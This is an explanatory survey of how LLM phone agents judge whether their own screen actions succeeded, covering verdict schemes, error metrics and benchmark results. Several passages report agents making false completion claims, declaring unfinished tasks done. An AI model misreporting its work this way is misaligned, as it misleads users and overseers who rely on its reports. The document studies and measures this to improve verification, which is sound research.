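# How LLM phone agents judge whether their own actions worked, and how those judgements fail

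## What a phone agent checks after each action

A phone agent is a program in which a language model reads a phone's screen and issues taps, swipes and typed text to carry out a task for its user, such as setting an alarm. The model writes out each action and other software passes it to the phone, but the action may not have the intended effect. Many phone agents therefore have the model, or a second one, compare the screens before and after each action and decide whether it worked. The component that decides this is a judge, which papers also call a reflector, a verifier or a critic.

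The agent's next action depends on this decision. If the judge approves a tap that failed, the agent carries on as though it had worked, and if the judge rejects a tap that worked, the agent may repeat or undo it.

### The loop

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide to agents that operate any kind of screen, not just phones, describes the basic cycle. The developer's program sends the model a task, runs the actions the model returns in order, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions. Each action produces a transition, which consists of the screen before, the action, and the screen after.

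In this basic cycle, the model doesn't have to state whether its last action worked. Any judgement it makes is part of choosing the next action from the new screenshot. Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues (2024) built an agent called M3A to try out their benchmark, *AndroidWorld*, and it makes this judgement in a separate stage. After each action, the model receives the screens before and after, the action, and its own reasons for choosing it. It then writes a short summary of what it intended, whether that succeeded, why it may have failed and what to do next. The model reads these summaries as its history when it chooses later actions, so a wrong judgement can mislead the agent long afterwards.

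With the GPT-4 Turbo model, M3A completed 30.6% of the benchmark's tasks in 2024, compared with 19.8% for a simplified version. The simplified version lacked both M3A's check and its operating guidelines, so the check may account for only part of the gap. A third agent, adapted from one made for the web, stored its actions but not their outcomes, and Rawles and colleagues saw it repeat actions, such as scrolling endlessly.

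The AndroidWorld benchmark has 116 tasks in 20 real Android apps, with details such as names and dates filled in at random for each run. Its scoring code mostly checks the phone's files, databases and settings to see whether the agent did the task, and uses the screen where that is impractical. After scores on AndroidWorld had passed 90%, *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark of 201 tasks. These tasks take an agent 27.8 steps on average, compared with 14.3 for AndroidWorld, and 62.2% of them involve several apps, compared with 9.5%. Many experiments use a subset of 117 MobileWorld tasks, which *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains leaves out those that require questions to the user or calls to outside tools.

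An agent in ordinary use has no such scoring code, because people wrote each of those checks for a known task, with access to data that apps don't normally expose. A judge usually has the task, two screenshots, and a record of recent actions.

### Why an issued action may not take effect

An action can fail because the agent chooses the right button but gets the coordinates wrong, or taps where the app expects a long press. The phone can also be at fault. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists slow networks that keep a page from loading, drawing delays that shift the target of a tap, and system interruptions. It criticises most existing agents for assuming that every action they issue executes. Such an agent treats the last step as done even when the screen hasn't changed, and often repeats the same ineffective action. The paper cites an earlier count across 1,265 task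 runs, in which timeouts from repeated ineffective actions made up 72.3% of failures.

*MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced four kinds of disturbance on physical phones running Chinese apps. At each step, there was a 20% chance that the software would introduce one of them. The table shows what each disturbance looks like, what the agent should do about it, and how often two agents, M3A and UI-TARS-1.5 (a model trained to operate screens), still finished the task. Without disturbances, M3A completed 40.7% of the same tasks and UI-TARS-1.5 completed 61.0%.

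| Disturbance | What happens | Right response | M3A | UI-TARS-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | The phone carries out the action twice | Go back a page | 22.8% | 60.8% |
| Unexecuted | The phone never receives the action | Issue it again | 16.7% | 60.3% |
| Delay | A loading page stays up | Wait | 22.4% | 60.5% |
| Pop-up | An advert or dialog covers the page | Close it | 3.9% | 41.6% |

The repeat case often begins when a program takes its screenshot too soon after a tap and captures the old page. The agent wrongly concludes that the tap failed and taps again. By then the first tap has gone through, so the second lands on whatever page came next. Wu and colleagues waited three seconds after every action in their tests, and MobileWorld gives agents a "wait" action, but no fixed pause suits every page. In the simulated delay case, the phone has already reached the new page behind the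 loading screen, so a tap made during loading also acts on a page that the agent cannot see.

Pop-ups lowered the performance of both agents most, perhaps because an agent has to notice the pop-up and then find and hit a small close button. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *D-GARA*, likewise found that permission dialogs, battery warnings and update prompts substantially lowered the success of Android agents. In *GUI-Robust* (2025), a test set of such abnormal situations, an agent should repeat a failed action and wait for a loading page, but stop and call a human when it meets a login page or a lost network connection. An agent that learns only that its action failed therefore still has to work out what went wrong and how to respond, which is one reason many judges also give an explanation.

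Newer models still have these problems. In *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended AndroidWorld to 236 tasks and interfered with 16 models as they worked. Their software imitated missed taps by changing a tap's coordinates before it reached the phone. This lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 74.2% to 69.9% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 72.9% to 68.6%. When the interface instead stopped responding for several steps, their success rates fell to 63.1% and 63.6%. People completed 94.1% of the same tasks undisturbed and stayed within a percentage point of that in both conditions. Training in the disturbed environment recovered much of the loss from one-step disturbances such as missed taps, but little of the loss from an unresponsive interface.

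All these figures depend on two abilities, noticing a problem and choosing a good way to recover from it. Task success alone cannot show whether a failed agent missed the problem or responded badly to it. To study noticing separately, researchers have to look at single transitions and define exactly what a correct verdict would be.

### Three questions about one step

One task in MobileWorld is to set a weekend alarm for 8:25 a.m. with a certain ringtone and vibration off. An agent might open the clock app's list of alarms and tap the plus button, which brings up a time picker. No alarm exists yet, so a judge that checks only whether the task is done would reject the tap. It would also reject nearly every step of every long task.

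A judge could instead check whether the screen changed. Software can do this by comparing pixels, without a language model, and it catches many failures. If the agent swipes to bring the ringtone setting into view and the list doesn't move, something went wrong. But a change is weak evidence that the action worked. A banner may have rotated, or a notification may have arrived. The action may also have done the opposite of what the agent intended. If vibration is already off and the agent taps the switch to turn it off, the screen changes because vibration is now on.

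Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Reflector*, define a valid step by two conditions, which they write as E and V. E, or execution success, holds if the action had the local effect it was meant to have. V, or task progress, holds if the result is a valid step toward the user's goal, given what has happened so far. A step counts as valid only if both hold:

valid step = E and V

V is a broad label that covers preparation, navigation, gathering information and recovering from an earlier mistake. Guo and colleagues include the time picker among their examples. Here are some transitions from different points in the alarm task.

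| Action and intention | Result | Screen changed | E | V | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tap the plus button to open the time picker | The picker opens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Swipe to bring the ringtone setting into view | The list stays still | No | No | No | No |
| Open the calendar app on purpose, with the clock app in plain view | The calendar opens | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Tap the clock icon but hit the calendar next to it | The calendar opens | Yes | No | No | No |
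| Press "home" to leave the calendar | The home screen appears | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two calendar rows show the same pair of screens but different failures. In one, the agent did what it intended, but the intention was wrong, so it needs a new plan. In the other, it had the right intention but missed its target, so it needs better aim. A judge that sees only the two screenshots cannot distinguish these cases. To assess E, it also needs the action and the intention behind it. To assess V, it needs the task and some history, without which pressing "home" in the last row might look like giving up.

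E can also fail even when the result is useful. Suppose the agent aims for the plus button but hits an old alarm, which opens an editing screen where it could still set 8:25. Strictly, this step is invalid because the action did not have its intended effect, though a sensible agent would carry on from there. V can also be unclear. In an unfamiliar app, an agent may have to open several menus before it finds the right one, and opening a wrong menu could count either as gathering information or as a wasted step. A judge's score depends partly on how the people who label transitions decide such cases.

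### Two errors and how to count them

A judge either accepts or rejects a step, and the step either is or is not valid, which gives four outcomes.

| | The step was valid | The step was invalid |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | Correct acceptance (CA) | False acceptance (FA) |
| **Judge rejects** | False rejection (FR) | Correct rejection (CR) |

False acceptance is the typical error of a lenient judge: it approves a step that failed or did not help. False rejection is the typical error of a strict one, which refuses a step that was valid. If the letters stand for the number of steps in each cell, plain accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right:

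accuracy = (CA + CR) / (CA + FA + FR + CR)

Balanced accuracy first works out how the judge does on valid steps and on invalid steps separately, and then takes the mean:

share of valid steps accepted = CA / (CA + FR)

share of invalid steps rejected = CR / (CR + FA)

balanced accuracy = (share of valid steps accepted + share of invalid steps rejected) / 2

The difference between plain and balanced accuracy matters because valid and invalid steps rarely come in equal numbers. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, of which 80 are valid. A judge that accepts every step has a plain accuracy of 80%, even though it catches no invalid steps. A second judge that accepts 60 of the 80 valid steps and rejects 18 of the 20 invalid ones has a lower plain accuracy, 78%. Balanced accuracy gives the first judge (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50% and the second (75% + 90%) / 2 = 82.5%. A judge that rejects every step or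 tosses a coin also scores about 50%, so a score of 50% means the verdicts are no more informative than chance.

Guo and colleagues' test set contains 1,082 phone actions, of which 613 are valid and 469 are not. A judge that accepted every action would be 56.7% accurate. This is lower than in the example only because their agent's steps failed more often. Some real judges err on this set mostly by accepting invalid actions, and others mostly by rejecting valid ones.

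Balanced accuracy also doesn't show how likely a particular "yes" is to be correct. In the example above, the second judge accepts 62 steps and is wrong about 2 of them, or 3%. If the same judge checks a weaker agent, with 40 valid steps in 100, it accepts 30 valid steps and 6 invalid ones, so 17% of its approvals are wrong even though its balanced accuracy is the same. The measure also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, which may not be appropriate when an agent is about to send money.

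### Who judges, and what the verdict is about

In self-judgement, the model that chose the action also judges its outcome. M3A does this with a second call to the same model. The VeriGUI agent of Zhang and colleagues combines the judgement with the choice of the next action. At each step, the model judges its previous action, picks a new one, and writes down an expected effect, which is a prediction of what the screen should show if the new action works. The alternative is a separate judge, a different model that had no part in choosing the action. This is appealing because a model that misread an icon when it chose a tap may misread the icon again when it judges the tap. Whether a separate judge does better in practice depends on the model used.

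A judge that runs separately adds a model call after every action, whichever model it uses. Guo and colleagues note that their condition without reflection removes only this extra call, and that the model may still reflect while choosing its next action. Comparing against that condition therefore measures what an explicit check adds to any checking the model already does.

Judging a step also differs from judging the whole task. The agent eventually makes a completion claim, a statement that the whole task is done. This claim can be false even when every step was valid, for example if the agent stops before setting the ringtone for the 8:25 alarm. It can also be true after a bad step, such as a detour through the calendar, if the agent recovered.

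False completion claims are common. On Wu and colleagues' basic tasks, Mobile-Agent-v2 completed 46.5% of tasks and wrongly declared the other 53.5% complete. UI-TARS-1.5 made false claims on only 17.4% of tasks, and most of its other failures came without a claim. It also made the opposite mistake on 2.3% of tasks, where it had met every condition but kept going until it ran out of steps. Outside phones, *CURA* (2026), a paper on alarms for agents that operate computers, reported that 64 of 71 failed runs ended with a completion claim. Benchmarks such as AndroidWorld and MobileWorld therefore check the result independently of the agent's claim.

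## Prompted judges in Mobile-Agent-v2 and MobileUse

The simplest way to build a judge is to show a general-purpose model screenshots from before and after an action, describe the action and ask for a verdict. This requires no training or labelled examples. M3A did this in 2024 and had the model write its judgement as free text. Other agents from the same year gave the model a short list of verdicts to choose from, so that the software running the agent could respond to each verdict in a fixed way.

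### The first lists of verdicts

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AppAgent v2*, used a judge while their agent was learning its way around an app. The agent tries out buttons and writes notes on what they do, then looks these notes up later when it carries out tasks. After each action in this exploration phase, the model compares the screens before and after and returns one of four verdicts:

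- BACK means that the action was wrong and the agent should return to the previous screen.
- INEFFECTIVE means that the action achieved nothing.
- CONTINUE means that the action did not do what the agent had described and did not advance the task, but that the agent can carry on.
- SUCCESS means that the action moved the task forward.

The model has to check whether the action matched its description (close to E) and whether it advanced the task (close to V). It also writes a note on what the button does with every verdict except INEFFECTIVE. If an action turns out to be irrelevant to the task, the agent goes back and adds it to a list of useless actions, which the model sees from then on. A wrong verdict can therefore put a useful action on that list, and a wrong note can mislead the agent in later tasks.

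Li and colleagues also let a person demonstrate tasks while the model took notes, partly because the model misjudged apps and buttons it did not understand. The agent completed 93.3% of the tasks in one benchmark with notes from demonstrations, and 84.4% with notes from its own exploration. Better judgement is only one possible reason for the gap, since a person also picks more useful buttons to try.

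Two months earlier, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mobile-Agent-v2*, had used a judge during the task itself. In their agent, GPT-4 keeps a written summary of progress, GPT-4V chooses each action, and a separate call to GPT-4V judges the result. This is self-judgement, but the judge sees the screens before and after the action, while the call that chooses the action sees only the current screen. The judge also gets the user's instruction, the action, the reasoning behind it, and a list of the text and icons on each screen with their positions. Its verdict triggers one of three responses.

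| Verdict | Example | What happens to the page | Does the action enter the history? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous | The agent opens the chat with contact B instead of contact A | The software returns to the previous page | No |
| Ineffective | The agent taps the blank space next to an icon | The phone stays where it is | No |
| Correct | The agent opens the chat with contact A | The phone stays on the new page | Yes |

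The agent's six actions do not include "Back", so the software goes back automatically after an "erroneous" verdict. The agent then sees the previous page again, with the judge's explanation, and chooses another action. After an "ineffective" verdict, the agent stays on the current page and chooses again.

These verdicts leave some cases unclear. Wang and colleagues define a correct operation as one that meets the agent's expectation and serves the user's instruction, which requires both E and V, but the corresponding answer in the prompt mentions only the expectation. If an agent opens the calendar on purpose when the task needs the clock, the prompt lets the judge either approve the action because the expectation held or reject it because the calendar is the wrong page.

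There is also no verdict for an action that changes the right page in the wrong way. If a tap turns vibration on instead of off, the action wasn't "ineffective", because the screen changed, but the agent is still on the correct page. An "erroneous" verdict would make the software leave the settings page with vibration still on. Going back doesn't necessarily undo what the agent did on a page, and it can't unsend a message.

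### What a wrong verdict does to the history

Mobile-Agent-v2 leaves rejected actions out of its history so that the agent doesn't repeat them. Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, so a history full of failed taps on the same spot makes another such tap more likely. The model that summarises progress also uses the history as its record of what the agent has done. It receives no screenshots, so it would probably count a failed action as done if that action stayed in the history.

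The agent's record of its past is therefore only as accurate as the judge's verdicts. Suppose the tap that should select the ringtone fails and the judge approves it. The tap enters the history, the summary lists the ringtone as set, and the agent moves on to the vibration setting. Only a later screenshot could reveal the error, and by then the screen may no longer show the ringtone.

A false rejection causes different problems depending on the judge's verdict. If the time picker opens and the judge calls this erroneous, the software closes the picker and records nothing about it in the history. The agent may then look for another route, or it may tap the plus button again and get the same verdict. A repeat is quite likely, because Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4V with a fixed seed and at temperature zero, which makes its answers to the same input nearly identical. If the judge instead calls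 a successful action ineffective, the phone keeps the change but the history doesn't mention it, so the agent may flip a switch back or send a message a second time.

### How much the judge helped Mobile-Agent-v2

Wang and colleagues removed the agent's parts one at a time to see what each contributed. They used 44 basic and 44 advanced tasks on real phones, half in English and half in Chinese.

| Version of the agent | Basic tasks completed | Advanced tasks completed |
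|---|---|---|
| Complete | 88.6% | 61.4% |
| Without the judge | 86.4% | 54.5% |
| Without the memory for details from earlier screens | 77.3% | 45.5% |
| Without the progress summary | 59.1% | 29.5% |

Without the judge, the agent completed one fewer basic task and three fewer advanced ones. A difference of four tasks out of 88 could easily be chance, and removing either of the other two parts had a larger effect. But the share of step-level decisions that were correct on advanced tasks also fell, from 80.3% to 72.4%.

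Wang and colleagues also measured how often the judge was right. The judge's accuracy was 96.5% on basic tasks in the phone's own apps in English, but 78.8% on advanced tasks in Chinese third-party apps. A judge that approved every action would have scored about 74% on those advanced tasks, because 74.1% of the agent's decisions were correct. On basic tasks in the same apps, approving every action would have scored 94.0%, slightly better than the actual judge's 92.5%.

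That comparison is rough because a correct decision can still fail on the phone. The judge could also still be useful, since catching one serious failure may matter more than several mistaken rejections. Checking this would require separate figures for valid and invalid steps. A later test on 1,082 phone actions provides those figures for other prompted judges.

### More feedback for the planner

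Successors to Mobile-Agent-v2 in 2025 changed both the verdicts and the information the rest of the agent received from them. *Mobile-Agent-E* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) kept three outcomes but broadened the first to "successful or partially successful", because some actions must be repeated several times before they achieve their purpose. For example, an agent may have to swipe up four times to reach a restaurant's reviews, and a strict judge could reject the first three swipes.

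Mobile-Agent-E also keeps failed actions in the history and labels them as failures. For each one, the judge describes the error and suggests possible causes and solutions. The model that chooses actions receives the last five actions and any errors among them, with an instruction to fix any unresolved failure. It can now choose "Back" as an action, which lets it decide how to recover. If the judge was wrong, the model still has a record of the action and can compare it with the current screen.

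This agent also has a separate planner, which breaks the task into subgoals. After a first failure, the model that chooses actions tries to solve the problem without the planner. After two failures in a row, the planner receives the recent errors and may change the current subgoal or the whole plan. After three in a row, the run ends.

These rules stop an agent from wasting dozens of steps on a hopeless approach, but two false rejections can lead the planner to replace a good plan, and a third ends the task. Such errors may well occur several times in a row, because a judge that misunderstands a page at one step will probably misunderstand it at the next. Mobile-Agent-E can also draw general tips from its record of actions and errors at the end of each task, so a wrong verdict may affect later tasks.

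Wang and colleagues had people review the recordings of 25 long tasks. With GPT-4o, 85.9% of the actions and 97.4% of the judge's verdicts were right. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 74.3% and 91.3%. Both judges did clearly better than one that approves everything, which would be right only as often as the actions were. Even so, 32% of the tasks with GPT-4o ended abnormally. These include runs that reached the limit of 40 steps or repeated an action too often, so we can't tell how many runs the judge ended, or how many of those it ended wrongly.

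*Mobile-Agent-v3* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reduced the verdicts to SUCCESS and FAILURE and put the detail into a written explanation. In one example, the agent clicks "Submit", but the next page doesn't open and an "Invalid credentials" message appears. Under the older scheme, the judge might have called this ineffective, which would suggest clicking again. The explanation given to the planner identifies the login details as the problem.

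The planner in Mobile-Agent-v3 receives the verdict after every action, without waiting for two failures. After a success, it moves any subgoal the agent has achieved to a list of completed ones. After a failure, it can reorder the subgoals, change one, insert a corrective step or return to an earlier strategy. A false acceptance can therefore lead it to mark an unfinished subgoal as completed, and a false rejection can make it change a plan that was working. If the judge wrongly rejects a step that brought up a booking code, the agent may also move on without saving the code, because the part of the agent that saves such details from the screen runs only after a SUCCESS verdict.

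Ye and colleagues noticed that their judge gave mostly positive verdicts, which could mean that it was too lenient or that most of the agent's steps were valid. They went beyond prompting and trained their own model, GUI-Owl, as a judge, using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. They kept only the rejections whose feedback led to a next step with a positive verdict. This selects for useful feedback but could let through some false rejections. If a judge wrongly tells an agent to redo a step and the agent redoes it successfully, the next verdict is positive and the mistaken rejection is kept.

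### Three judges in MobileUse

A judge that checks one action at a time can approve every step even when the steps don't lead toward the goal. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025) therefore built MobileUse, an agent with three judges, each covering a different stretch of the task.

| What it judges | When it runs | What it sees | A mistake it caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | After the action | The screens before and after, with boxes around the parts that changed | The agent typed a file name without clearing the default name |
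| Recent steps | After repeated actions, repeated screenshots or several rejected actions | The last three to five actions, any verdicts on them, and a progress summary | The agent kept trying to tap an input box while the keyboard was in the way |
| The whole task | When the agent claims completion | All actions and verdicts, and the last four screenshots | The agent stopped before it had finished |

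The file name example shows why it helps to describe an error in words. The text appeared in the right box on the right page, so neither "wrong page" nor "no change" would have described the problem. Given the judge's explanation, the agent cleared the box and typed the name again.

The judge of recent steps sees only text, so it depends on earlier verdicts. If the judge of single actions approved a failed tap, the judge of recent steps receives a record of a successful tap. Its triggers depend less on those verdicts, because software can detect a repeated action or screenshot without calling a model.

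MobileUse's judge of the whole task checks the agent's claim that it has finished and sends it back to work if something is missing. Mobile-Agent-v2 had no such check and ended the run when the agent chose "stop". This may partly explain why it made many false completion claims in MobileBench-OL even though it judged each action.

### Checking only when the agent is unsure

Li and colleagues found that the judge of single actions sometimes made the agent worse. Its mistakes could lead the agent to a wrong page or make it repeatedly correct the same supposed error. They also observed that most of the agent's actions were correct. Checking a correct action can only confirm it or introduce a problem.

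Suppose that 95 of an agent's 100 actions are valid, and that its judge accepts 90 of those and rejects four of the five invalid ones. The judge's balanced accuracy is high, at about 87%, but five of its nine rejections are wrong.

MobileUse reduces this risk by skipping the check when the agent is confident in its action. When the agent's model writes an action, it begins with the type, such as "click" or "swipe". This type usually consists of one or two tokens, the pieces in which a language model produces text, and the model assigns a probability to each token. The confidence is the mean of the logarithms of these probabilities:

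confidence = (log p₁ + ... + log pₖ) / k

Here k is the number of tokens in the action type, and p₁ to pₖ are their probabilities. A confidence of 0 means the model gave every token a probability of 100%, and lower values mean less certainty. The judge runs only if the confidence is at or below a chosen threshold, so a threshold of 0 makes it check every action. For a one-token action type, a threshold of −0.001 means the judge runs unless the model gave that token a probability above 99.9%. At −0.01, the cutoff is about 99%.

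If the type has two tokens with probabilities of 99.9% and 98%, their logarithms are about −0.001 and −0.020. The confidence is then about −0.011, so the judge runs with either threshold. The calculation takes almost no extra compute, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities. Li and colleagues had that access because they ran an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, on their own machines.

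They measured the effect of each part on AndroidWorld by adding the parts one after another.

| Version of the agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Without judges | 49.5% |
| With the judge of single actions | 55.2% |
| Also with the judge of recent steps | 56.1% |
| Also with the judge of the whole task | 58.6% |
| With single actions checked only at low confidence | 61.6% |
| Also with exploration of the apps beforehand | 62.9% |

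The judge of single actions brought the largest gain, and using it less often added another 3 percentage points, or about three and a half tasks out of 116. This further gain came entirely from the easy tasks, where success rose from 70.5% to 78.7%. All three judges together had raised success on easy tasks by only about 5 points. Unnecessary checks had apparently made the agent fail a good number of tasks it could otherwise have completed. Li and colleagues show one such run, in which a wrong verdict led directly to a wrong action. With the confidence test, the judge never ran on that task and the agent completed it.

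MobileUse also compared thresholds for running the judge. At −0.001, the judge ran less often and the agent completed more tasks than with constant checking. At −0.01, the agent skipped more than 85% of the checks, and its success rate fell by less than 1.5%. A small number of checks therefore seems to provide most of the benefit.

Li and colleagues examined the harm directly by comparing the outcome of each task with and without the judges. The judges turned 18 failures into successes, or 30.5% of the tasks the agent had failed without them. They report that 7.0% of the previously successful tasks became failures, which works out at four out of 57. The gains outweigh the losses, but the 7.0% is not the share of verdicts that were wrong, because an agent can recover from a wrong verdict and still complete the task, and a task can fail on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the judge.

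The benefit also depends on the model, because a prompted judge is limited by how well the model reads the two screens. With a version of Qwen2.5-VL about a tenth of the size, MobileUse completed only 21.6% of tasks, and Li and colleagues describe the judges as almost useless at that size.

A few months later, some of the same researchers reused the three judges in *ColorAgent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They added them to an agent with a stronger, specially trained model, and its success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 65.1% to 70.3%, or by about six tasks. *ColorAgent* describes the judge of single actions as checking every step, without the confidence test. The gain suggests that prompted judges can still help a better agent, but it doesn't show which of the three was responsible.

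### When the agent is confident and wrong

The confidence test works only if the agent tends to be less sure of the actions that go wrong. There is reason to doubt this, because the test measures confidence only in the type of action. An agent that wants to open the clock app can be almost certain that it should click, and still give coordinates that land on the calendar. It may also be sure that it should type, but enter the wrong text. In more than 85% of steps, the agent gave its action type a probability above roughly 99%, but it seems unlikely to have been that reliable about where to tap or what to type.

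Including the coordinates in the measure would not be a simple fix. A button covers many pixels, so a model may spread its probability over many points that would all work. A low probability for one exact point would then be weak evidence that the tap would miss. A model can also misread an icon and be entirely confident about the wrong button, and no measure based on its own probabilities would help much with that.

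Failures on the phone's side are even harder for this method to catch, because the model's confidence is set before the phone receives the action. If the agent chooses the right button but the phone doesn't register the tap, the confidence is as high as if the tap had worked. The same is true when a page loads slowly or a pop-up appears after the agent has made its choice. Wu and colleagues reproduced these kinds of disturbance on physical phones, and a check triggered by low confidence would often skip them. Software that compares the screenshots from before and after an action could at least detect when nothing changed.

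The results by difficulty are weak evidence of such missed errors. When MobileUse began to skip checks, success fell from 52.8% to 50.0% on medium tasks and from 31.6% to 29.0% on hard ones. AndroidWorld has 36 medium tasks and 19 hard ones, so each drop amounts to about one task or less and may be chance, but the drops are also consistent with the agent skipping a few checks that mattered. The small overall loss at the −0.01 threshold is also hard to interpret, because success rates can't show whether the remaining checks caught nearly all the important errors or the agent missed more errors but made fewer false rejections.

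The other two judges in MobileUse catch some of the failures that the confidence test misses. If a tap fails and the agent keeps repeating it, the repetition triggers the judge of recent steps. But if the agent continues as if the tap had worked, there is no repetition to trigger that judge. The judge of the whole task can miss the failure too. In the alarm task, for example, the agent might fail to set the ringtone early on and then spend several steps on the time and the vibration. The judge would then receive the last four screenshots, which may no longer show the ringtone, and an action history that lists the ringtone as selected.

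## Q-Reflector and a test of judges on 1,082 phone actions

MobileUse's results show how its judges changed the number of tasks completed, but not how many failed actions the judges caught or how many useful ones they rejected. In 2026, Guo and colleagues measured both for a range of models, using 613 valid and 469 invalid actions from AndroidWorld. They also trained their own judge, Q-Reflector, and tested whether it helped phone agents complete tasks. An earlier version of their paper, *StepReflect*, contains the same test with a somewhat different judge, as well as runs with several other agents.

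### What the judges saw

Each test item is one transition. The judge receives the screenshots from before and after the action, a short description of each screen, the action and its purpose, the user's task, and the agent's current subgoal. It also receives up to five earlier steps toward that subgoal. Guo and colleagues left out steps toward other subgoals because unrelated changes might mislead the judge. The judge then labels the transition valid or invalid and gives a brief reason. All the models received the same input, so the differences in their scores come from the models.

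### Labels that began as GPT-5.2's drafts

To label the steps, Guo and colleagues first had GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, judge each transition. They used a prompt from *Agent-SAMA* (2025), an agent that treats an app as a set of screens connected by actions. The researchers then checked the verdicts by hand and corrected those where the model had confused an intermediate step with the end of the task, or the agent's intention with what the screen showed.

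Having a model draft labels saves work, but people who review those labels tend to agree with them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers label the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations. They then measured GPT-4's labels against the crowdworkers' using F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right labels without adding wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found the same tendency in experts, whose agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions.

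Those tasks had several defensible answers. There is less room for disagreement about whether a list has scrolled, so a draft should have less influence on judgements of execution success. It could have more influence on judgements of task progress, which are often less clear-cut.

If GPT-5.2's drafts influenced the labels, they pulled the labels toward its verdicts, which would make it look better in the test. Yet its test verdicts disagree with the final labels on about 321 of the 1,082 steps, and it rejected 298 steps that the authors had labelled valid. The authors must have overturned many of its drafts, unless the drafts were much better than its later verdicts. If they missed any mistaken rejections in the drafts, those valid steps are now labelled invalid, so GPT-5.2 may reject even more valid steps than the figures suggest.

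The labels could also favour Q-Reflector because the same people labelled its training examples in the same way, although those examples come from different benchmarks. Q-Reflector could therefore have learned how these labellers treat borderline steps, along with any of GPT-5.2's mistakes that they overlooked. The other models had only the instructions to guide them.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, describe a similar problem with medical images. If a model learns from labels with systematic errors and researchers use labels from the same source as the reference, anyone who agrees with the model's mistakes counts as correct. In their study, an AI assistant appeared to raise students' accuracy on 50 knee X-rays from 60.4% to 65.3%. When the researchers used a panel of radiologists as the reference and left out unclear images, the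 gain was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

A fairer comparison of Q-Reflector with other judges would use labels from people who hadn't seen the drafts. Annotators could also make a first judgement before seeing the model's answer, as they did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a text-labelling project.

### Strict and lenient models

The table lists the judges from strictest to most lenient. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B is a later version of the GUI-Owl model that Ye and colleagues trained to operate phones. The Qwen models are open general-purpose models. Labels such as "8B" give a model's size in billions of parameters.

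| Judge | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.66% | 96.80% | 56.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 40.95% | 94.88% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.39% | 95.10% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4o | 51.88% | 84.86% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.05% | 81.02% | 74.0% |
| Q-Reflector | 86.79% | 76.12% | 81.5% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 92.33% | 57.78% | 75.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 96.25% | 6.40% | 51.3% |

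The two Qwen2.5 models make opposite errors. The smaller one approved almost everything, including 439 of the 469 invalid steps, while the larger one approved only 96 of the 613 valid steps. Both have a balanced accuracy not far above the 50% expected from a coin toss, but a developer who replaced one with the other would see a very different kind of failure. A model's size and maker don't seem to predict whether it will be strict or lenient.

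GPT-5.2 and GUI-Owl are more useful judges and have similar balanced accuracy, but they also tend to err in opposite directions. Here are their results as approximate numbers of steps.

| | GPT-5.2 | GUI-Owl-1.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid steps accepted | 315 | 566 |
| Valid steps rejected | 298 | 47 |
| Invalid steps accepted | 23 | 198 |
| Invalid steps rejected | 446 | 271 |

GPT-5.2 rejected 744 steps, and about 298 of those rejections (40%) were wrong, compared with only about 23 of its 338 approvals (7%). GUI-Owl approved 764 steps, and about 198 of those approvals (26%) were wrong, as were about 47 of its 318 rejections (15%). An agent should therefore be more wary of rejections when GPT-5.2 is the judge, and of approvals when GUI-Owl is. These percentages depend on how often the agent's steps fail. When most steps are valid, an even larger share of a strict judge's rejections are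 wrong.

The wording of the test prompt in *StepReflect* may partly explain why GPT-5.2 was so strict. The model had to judge whether the transition was "valid and aligned with the current subgoal". It could have taken this to mean that the action must complete the subgoal, even though a subgoal such as setting the alarm to 8:25 takes several taps. When Guo and colleagues later used GPT-5.2 to write training examples, they warned it that a subgoal may require multiple actions. The test prompt has no such warning, so clearer instructions might have prevented some of the 298 false rejections.

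In live runs, GPT-5.2 also often compared the agent's stated target with the action the phone carried out, while the trained judge focused on what had changed on the screen. A tap that misses its target is strictly invalid even if it lands somewhere useful, so some of GPT-5.2's disagreements with the labels may be about what counts as a valid step more than about what the screen shows.

Guo and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 and the other API models without extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. These models are also no longer the newest, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would do with extended reasoning. The scores do show that a capable model can be a very unbalanced judge.

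### Writing down what should happen

Guo and colleagues built Q-Reflector on Qwen3-VL-8B, which is small enough for developers to run on their own hardware. Before giving a verdict, Q-Reflector writes a precondition, which describes what the screen must be like for the action to work, and a postcondition, which describes the local effect the action should have. It then checks the postcondition against the screenshots, assesses whether the result is progress toward the task, and answers "Yes" or "No".

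For the tap on the plus button in the alarm task, the precondition might be that the alarm list is open and the button is visible, and the postcondition that a time picker appears. The postcondition check tests E (execution success), and the progress check tests V (task progress). This should make the judge less likely to reject the tap just because there is no 8:25 alarm yet.

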